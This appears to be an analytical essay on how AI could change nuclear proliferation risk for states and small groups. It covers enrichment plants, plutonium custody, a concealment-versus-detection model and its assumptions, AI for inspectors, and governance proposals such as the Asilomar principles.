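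On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the first commercial plant to enrich uranium with lasers, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). Global Laser Enrichment wants to build it in Kentucky for $1.76 billion. According to Fakti's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*, the licence allows up to 6 million separative work units a year and enrichment to at most 8%, but the company hasn't made a final investment decision and doesn't expect to start production until 2030.

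Laser enrichment worries arms-control specialists because a plant might be easier to hide. Studies have found that a laser plant needs less space and power than a centrifuge plant, according to WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site* (2026). But the technology doesn't look easy to copy. Global Laser Enrichment was negotiating over the Kentucky project in 2014, and nobody has yet used the process commercially. A government that wanted a small secret plant soon would probably choose centrifuges, which Kemp thinks nearly any state could build.

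### The barrier changes without the rating changing

A country that acquires an enrichment plant is much more likely to be able to make fissile material, but it may be no more likely to end up with a weapon. It may not want one, and inspectors and other governments can watch the plant. The barrier to a weapon then depends on institutions such as inspections, rather than on the physical difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

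AI uplift can look identical before and after more countries become able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In a hypothetical case with deliberately extreme numbers, two governments decide to build a bomb, and an AI system raises each one's chance of building a working device from 50% to 100%.

| | Government without a plant | Government with a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of obtaining fissile material | 2% | 100% |
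| Chance of not being stopped | 50% | 1% |
| Chance of a weapon without AI | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a weapon with AI | 1% | 1% |
| Absolute uplift | 0.5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Absolute uplift if nobody could stop it | 1 percentage point | 50 percentage points |

A developer that estimated uplift for these two governments would give both the same low rating. If inspections then collapsed and nobody else intervened, the rating for the first government would still be roughly right, but the rating for the second would be wrong by a factor of 100.

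If a government already has a plant that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, a failure of inspections is enough to create a serious danger. A government without one would also have to complete years of industrial work.

An enrichment plant also gives other countries less warning, since its owner could go from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium in months or less, depending on the plant's size.

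Inspectors can watch a declared plant more easily than a hidden one because they know where it is and can visit often. The harder problem is that a civilian plant trains people who could build a second one elsewhere. The Saudi agreement opens a way to enrichment but leaves out the Additional Protocol, the best tool for checking that enrichment stays at one site.

### Countries that could build a bomb and haven't

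One counterargument is that nuclear latency has mostly been harmless. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all enriched uranium for decades without building a weapon. By Fuhrmann and Tkach's count, most countries that acquired enrichment or reprocessing never built nuclear weapons.

The record may be even more reassuring than it looks, because many of the ten countries that armed had built their plants to make weapons. The one-in-three rate therefore doesn't measure the chance that a country with a civilian plant will end up with a bomb.

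Fuhrmann argues in *Influence without Arms* (2024) that the ability to build a bomb can itself deter enemies and win influence, so a government might stop at latency and still get some of the benefits of a weapon. He also finds that latency can provoke conflict and arms races. Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that governments can extract concessions by threatening to arm, but that the threat works less well when a country is very close to a bomb, because other governments doubt its promise to stop.

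Restraint can be in a government's own interest, which makes it more reliable than a promise, but that interest depends on circumstances. Most of the best-known latent states had American protection or few dangerous neighbours, and a Saudi government that enriched uranium next door to Iran might not have either for long. The crown prince has already said that Saudi Arabia would get a nuclear weapon if Iran did.

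The good record of latent states therefore supports a low estimate of the danger, and I think it should make people less alarmed about South Korea. But scarce fissile material is no longer a physical barrier for a country with an enrichment plant. If such a country has no bomb, that is because its leaders decided against one or expected to be caught.

### Plants that the host doesn't control

Another reply is that a country can have nuclear fuel, or even an enrichment plant on its territory, without being able to enrich uranium by itself.

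One method is shared ownership. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities own the other third, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). A partner that wanted to misuse a plant would have to deceive the others or break with them openly. Shared ownership is much less useful against leaks. A. Q. Khan got Urenco's centrifuge designs while working for one of its Dutch subcontractors, and took them to Pakistan.

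A "black box" plant is meant to keep the host country from learning how the equipment works. The supplier's staff run the sealed machines, and the host gets the fuel. This arrangement is under discussion for Saudi Arabia, but Davenport points out that it's unclear how the United States would keep knowledge from reaching Saudi officials or secure the plant in a war.

The host could also seize the building. Its engineers would never have opened the machines, and they might struggle to repair them or make more. Sealed equipment therefore preserves part of the physical barrier, although it's hard to say how much. A government that needed only a few bombs might not need the machines to last long.

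The simplest arrangement is to have no enrichment plant. A country can buy its fuel abroad and return the spent fuel to the supplier, as Iran does with Russia for the Bushehr power station, so that plutonium in spent fuel doesn't build up in the country. Matthew Kroenig, a former US defence official quoted by the Atlantic Council, thinks the Saudi study should reach this conclusion, since many countries with peaceful nuclear programmes already rely on imported fuel.

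Countries that buy enriched uranium may reasonably worry about being cut off. Global Laser Enrichment promotes its Kentucky plant partly as a way to reduce American dependence on imports from adversaries. The United States will find it awkward to tell Saudi Arabia to rely on foreign enrichment if it doesn't want to do so itself.

Shared ownership and fuel contracts limit the effect of spreading technology, but like treaty safeguards, they are institutional barriers, which can fail if a partner leaves the company or a supplier breaks the contract. Of these arrangements, only imported fuel fully preserves the physical barrier, because the country never gets an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

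### More plutonium to guard

More enrichment plants would make little difference to small groups. A group that stole reactor fuel enriched to 5%, or even HALEU enriched to just under 20%, would still have to enrich it further, and no small group is known to be able to do that. A plant would matter to them only if it made highly enriched uranium.

Separated plutonium is much more worrying because a thief wouldn't have to enrich it. The US government is negotiating with five companies that want to use nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium for advanced reactor fuel or research, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026). That is about 2,500 significant quantities. A deal would give private companies access to weapons-grade plutonium for the first time, according to Nilsen's *The Trump administration is working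 on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium* (2026).

The world's total plutonium wouldn't change, but the plan could add several sites, and Bunn thinks sites matter more than tonnage. If a country has ten stores, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a successful theft in any year, the chance of at least one theft is about 1% a year. Five more equally well-guarded stores would raise it to about 1.5%, while one poorly guarded new store with a one-in-100 chance would add nearly a percentage point.

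Transport adds to the risk. According to the American Nuclear Society, more than half of the thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material reported to the IAEA happened in transit. However, nearly all of them involved material that is useless for a bomb and probably much less well guarded than plutonium.

The Department of Energy requires each company to submit detailed plans for security, transport and storage, and says it will insist on continuous monitoring and strict independent oversight. Three Democratic members of Congress still think the transfer would make it easier for terrorists or hostile states to get a weapon, according to Nilsen. They also argue that the United States can't discourage other countries from using plutonium as fuel if it does so itself. If South Korea and others followed, there would be more plutonium stores, spread across more countries, and the rating for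 small groups would depend on the worst-guarded store.

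## Whether AI can lower the barriers themselves

In most of the examples so far, AI helped with one step and left the others unchanged. In one, an AI system tripled a small group's chance of building a device, but the group's chance of obtaining fissile material stayed at one in 1,000, so the absolute uplift was tiny. AI might also change the chance of obtaining material. It could help someone enrich uranium, hide an enrichment plant or steal from a stockpile, and it could also help inspectors and guards catch them.

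### Making the material

The usual reason for not worrying that AI will help states produce fissile material is that AI supplies information, while production requires an industry. David Allison of Yale and Stephen Herzog of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies think other new tools could lower that barrier. Their 2025 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, considers a government that combines AI advice on enrichment and reprocessing with 3D printers, which might make parts it would otherwise have to import. Simulation software could also replace some of the physical tests that other countries might notice.

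Nobody sells AI for making bombs, but Allison and Herzog don't expect that to slow AI's progress in weapons-related work. AI companies try to improve their models across mathematics, coding and science because that attracts more customers, and some of those skills are also useful for weapons work.

Montgomery is more skeptical of 3D printers. Operators need considerable skill, large parts are difficult to print, and governments already control some of the powders. Ordering those powders could also alert an intelligence agency. He sees no evidence that 3D printing has made weapons of mass destruction more likely to spread, but the study he cites is from 2017, which is rather old for a technology that keeps improving.

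None of these tools gives a small group the premises, money and suppliers it lacks. A government with engineers and factories could benefit more. But if Kemp is right, most such governments could make the material anyway, and AI would mainly save them time.

### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog worry more about concealment. They built a mathematical model of a race between governments that hide weapons programmes and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that look for them.

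Each side has a score. The hiders start at 20 and the detectors at 50, because most specialists think detectors currently have a clear lead. The hiders' score follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and levelling off as it approaches 120:

hiders' score after *t* years = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

The growth rate *g* is 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19 a year, depending on how fast AI improves. The ceiling of 120 stands for limits that better advice can't remove, such as the amount of material a plant can process. The detectors improve in steps, to 55 in year 3 and 59 in year 7, because governments have mostly upgraded detection after a crisis.

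Subtracting the detectors' score from the hiders' score gives the gap, which determines the chance that someone detects a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

If the hiders are 10 points behind, the chance of detection is 98%. If the scores are level, it is 55%, and if the hiders are 10 points ahead, it is 12%. The chance never falls below 10%, because a secret can always come out.

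Allison and Herzog also assume 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. They assign each of about ten technologically advanced NPT members a 0.5% chance of starting a programme in any year. As a check, they take the four secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024 and exclude two that began before 1991. The remaining two give a rate of about 0.06 a year. This check is limited because it counts only programmes that were discovered, while the study is about undetected ones.

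The result is the number of attempts that would go undetected over ten years. The table compares the article's figures with those from a much simpler calculation.

| AI growth | Doubling time, ignoring the ceiling | Year the hiders pull ahead | 0.05 × 0.9 × years left | Article's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 years | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 25 months | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Fast | 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

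The simple version works because the chance of detection changes abruptly. Detectors catch nearly every attempt until the hiders pull ahead, and soon afterwards about 90% of attempts escape detection. In the slow case, the hiders catch up after 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years, so the simple version gives 0.05 × 0.9 × 3.7, or about 0.17.

### How much the assumptions decide

The speed of AI therefore matters in this model only because it determines when the hiders overtake the detectors. Even if that happened on the first day, the expected number of undetected attempts would be at most 0.05 × 0.9 × 10, or 0.45, and the fast case is already close to that limit.

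The date when the hiders catch up depends heavily on the starting scores. If the hiders started at 10 instead of 20, they wouldn't catch up within the decade in the slow case, and the expected number of undetected attempts would fall from 0.17 to less than 0.01. Nobody can check whether 10 or 20 is correct, because the scores have no units.

A low enough ceiling matters just as much. With a ceiling of 50, the figure for fast growth would fall from 0.40 to about 0.03, because the hiders would never overtake the detectors. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings between 100 and 140, all far above the detectors' highest score of 59, so the physical barrier in their model never keeps the hiders behind.

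The growth rates also come from other fields. The slow rate resembles the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images, while the fast one is based on the observation that some AI capabilities double every seven months. An AI system could become twice as good at coding without making an enrichment plant any easier to hide.

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to think about the problem and don't claim it is a forecast. They also published a version that readers can run with their own numbers.

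### If more governments are tempted

The article's most alarming figure comes from a further assumption, that governments will try more often if they think they can get away with it. Allison and Herzog let the number of attempts rise steeply once the hiders are about 40 points ahead, up to a maximum of four times the original rate. With fast AI growth, the expected number of undetected attempts then rises from 0.40 to 1.44. The chance of at least one in ten years goes from 33% to 76%. (The equations as printed give about 1.34 rather than 1.44, which makes little difference to the argument.)

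Allison and Herzog's possible fourfold increase in attempts is a guess based on plausibility rather than any precedent. Some increase does seem likely, because better concealment would matter most to the weak countries that Debs and Monteiro describe, which hold back for fear of being attacked before they finish a weapon.

Better detection would help in some of these cases. Allison and Herzog imagine a crash programme that raises the detectors' score to 62 in year 1, 72 in year 3 and 82 in year 6, and makes detection more sensitive to the gap.

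| AI growth | Year the hiders pull ahead, with the crash programme | Undetected attempts without it | Undetected attempts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Not within ten years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Medium | 7.2 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Fast, with more governments tempted | 1.4 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If growth is fast, the programme delays the hiders by only about four months, so it achieves very little unless the number of attempts also depends on the gap. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case, governments would gain more from controlling AI and reducing other countries' reasons to want a bomb.

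### Hidden programmes and finished bombs

The model counts undetected attempts, not weapons built. Libya hid enrichment work from inspectors for years but says it never enriched any uranium, and cases like this make the model too pessimistic. The model is too optimistic about cases like North Korea, which built nuclear weapons even though its false declaration was discovered within months.

In the model, today's risk is low almost entirely because an attempt would be detected. At the starting scores, the chance of catching an attempt is nearly 100%, and the model includes no separate chance that the programme fails because its centrifuges don't work. OpenAI, by contrast, relies mainly on the difficulty of getting the material, equipment and expertise. If Allison and Herzog are right, a developer could be correct that bombs are hard to build and still miss how AI affects the ability to hide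 a programme.

In the model, moving from slow to fast AI growth raises the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years from 16% to 33%, even if no more governments are tempted. An increase of 17 percentage points would be hard to call low uplift. But the estimate depends on the scores, and it covers only states because the model leaves out thieves.

### Montgomery's reasons for expecting little change

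Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. People first get access to it, then use it regularly, then change their existing systems to fit it. In the last stage, everyone else reacts. A technology can get stuck at any of these stages, so he thinks its final effect is usually small.

The first stage is easy with AI, since almost any government can use a chatbot. The next two are harder because they depend on the user's staff and organisation. When Pakistan switched from a simple centrifuge to the design Khan had stolen, it had to change the rest of its enrichment plans too, which caused delays. A bomb programme that adopts AI could also be delayed if the advice doesn't suit its equipment or its managers won't reorganise their work.

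Montgomery's argument about the last stage is that the spread of centrifuges ended up slowing down the nuclear programmes of Khan's customers. They bought centrifuges that used the same parts, so foreign intelligence agencies learned what to look for. When Khan's network was exposed, some of its customers' plans were exposed too, and knowledge of the machines later helped others sabotage Iran's enrichment.

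This argument works less well for AI, because buying parts leaves a trail but asking an AI system for help may not. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) points out that people can now run powerful open models on their own computers, where the developer can't see the questions or enforce its safety rules. An intelligence agency would then have no purchasing network to infiltrate.

The government would still have to build the plant, though, and AI could do less to hide the plant than to hide the process of learning to build it. Montgomery notes that a building full of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and heat probably led to the discovery of North Korea's site at Kangson.

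North Korea is also an exception to Montgomery's pattern. It chose a better centrifuge than Libya or Iran did and soon learned to make the parts itself, which no doubt helped it build a larger stockpile. AI might likewise help a competent programme considerably but a badly run one only a little. The average effect across countries could then be small, as Montgomery expects, even if the effect in one or two of them were serious.

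A more recent study, *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2026), falls somewhere between his view and that of Allison and Herzog. Bajema and Zarka spent a year mapping how AI might affect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons over the next five to ten years. They concluded that its effect "does not yet constitute a revolution" but needs careful attention.

### Getting past the guards

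For small groups, the barrier to worry about is custody. Lackner and Kara report on two online meetings between nuclear security experts and AI industry representatives, in July and October 2025, and on separate consultations. Participants in the meetings considered how criminals might misuse AI to steal the most sensitive nuclear material or sabotage a facility, but not weaknesses in the AI systems that nuclear sites use. The experts generally expected AI to help more with gathering information and planning than with carrying out an attack.

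These were discussions rather than experiments, so they don't measure the uplift. But even a modest effect on theft would multiply any effect on building a device. If the AI system that tripled a small group's chance of building a device also doubled the group's chance of obtaining material, the absolute uplift would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 percentage points. That is still very low, but a developer that tested only its model's knowledge of weapons would miss the increase.

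Digital security is the part of custody most likely to have changed recently. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

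Neither decision shows that someone could use AI to break into a nuclear store. Developers restrict the most dangerous capabilities, and a thief would still have to carry the material away. But nuclear sites depend on computers as well as on fences and guards, and security reviews from 2024 would have assumed less capable attackers. This gives site managers good reason to repeat those reviews, and AI developers good reason not to assume that nuclear material is as secure as it was.

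Guards can use AI too. Pan and Cheng describe software that lets security staff search camera footage with questions in ordinary language. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Tools & Emerging Technologies*, Herzog has proposed a six-month US-China trial to find out whether AI can improve the protection of civilian nuclear material. Until someone runs such trials, it is hard to say whether AI helps thieves or guards more.

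### AI for inspectors

AI might also make it harder for governments to hide nuclear weapons work. Pan and Cheng report that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has used AI for years to look for signs of nuclear tests and weapons programmes abroad. Two American laboratories are developing a system that searches data from reprocessing plants for anomalies and alerts IAEA inspectors to possible diversion of nuclear material.

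Reprocessing plants are a sensible place to start because their nuclear material accounts are hard to balance. Software might detect when several small irregularities that look harmless individually happen together, though it can't make a plant's instruments more precise.

The IAEA has also recognised that AI could speed up the review of surveillance footage. Even a system that only picked out the footage worth watching could save inspectors a lot of time. Allison and Herzog add that the agency is applying machine learning to remote monitoring, and that researchers have had some early success combining AI with thermal satellite images. But governments disguise their nuclear sites, which makes automatic detection difficult.

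Trials have had mixed results. Montgomery cites a project that tried to identify weapons-related activity from news articles but missed risks that were already known. Governments could also use AI to create fake images and false reports to hide a programme.

Even good software may take years to reach inspectors. Allison and Herzog blame bureaucracy, commercial secrecy, the time needed to validate new methods, and governments' concerns about their sovereignty. In their model, concealment therefore improves continuously, while detection improves only with each upgrade.

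Some of the delay is reasonable. An inspector who suspects a government of diverting plutonium has to explain why to the IAEA's board, and the suspected country is unlikely to accept a computer's flag as an adequate explanation. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI used in verification to meet existing standards of explainability and validity, with humans accountable for the result. It also calls for the systems to be protected so that governments can't use them to learn how to avoid detection.

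AI can't replace inspectors' access to nuclear sites. If inspectors have no working cameras at an Iranian site, they have no footage for AI to review. Better detection also helps only if other governments respond.

### A tax and seven principles

Pan and Cheng suggest treating AI's contribution to weapons risks like pollution, a harm that a company causes others without paying for it. Governments would tax an AI product according to how much it could help someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could reduce its tax by adding safety features, restricting access or building tools for inspectors and export officials. Countries could also offer trade benefits to responsible developers and put tariffs on countries that didn't do their part.

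Setting the tax would require estimating each model's nuclear uplift. OpenAI says nobody can fully study this outside a classified setting, and Pan and Cheng admit the effects may be impossible to quantify precisely. The tax would also be hard to collect on an open model once people had copied it onto their own computers. Rewarding companies for building detection tools has fewer of these problems, because a government can test whether a tool works.

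Pan and Cheng hoped the 2026 NPT conference would discuss how AI could support the treaty, but it ended without an agreed document. Earlier that year, on 8 and 9 April, more than 100 people from universities, governments, research institutions and the AI industry met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI in relation to nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers adopted seven principles afterwards, but the participants did not formally adopt them, so the principles don't commit the companies that attended.

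The Asilomar principles address the possibility that AI could weaken existing barriers. They call for protection against AI-assisted attacks on nuclear facilities, including attempts to steal material, and for measures that reduce countries' reasons to seek weapons. But Berke and colleagues don't estimate how large any of these effects might be.

The meeting also gives little independent support to the earlier warnings. Herzog, who co-wrote the mathematical model, and Pan, who co-wrote the tax proposal, both helped organise it. The James Martin Center, which convened it, also helped found the Vienna centre that published Lackner and Kara's report. Several publications therefore come from one fairly small group of specialists, while Montgomery, who expects little change, works elsewhere.

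One of the principles is that developers should assess, before releasing a model, whether it could lower practical barriers to making or using weapons. For nuclear weapons, they would have to consider whether the model could help with concealment and theft as well as with building a bomb.
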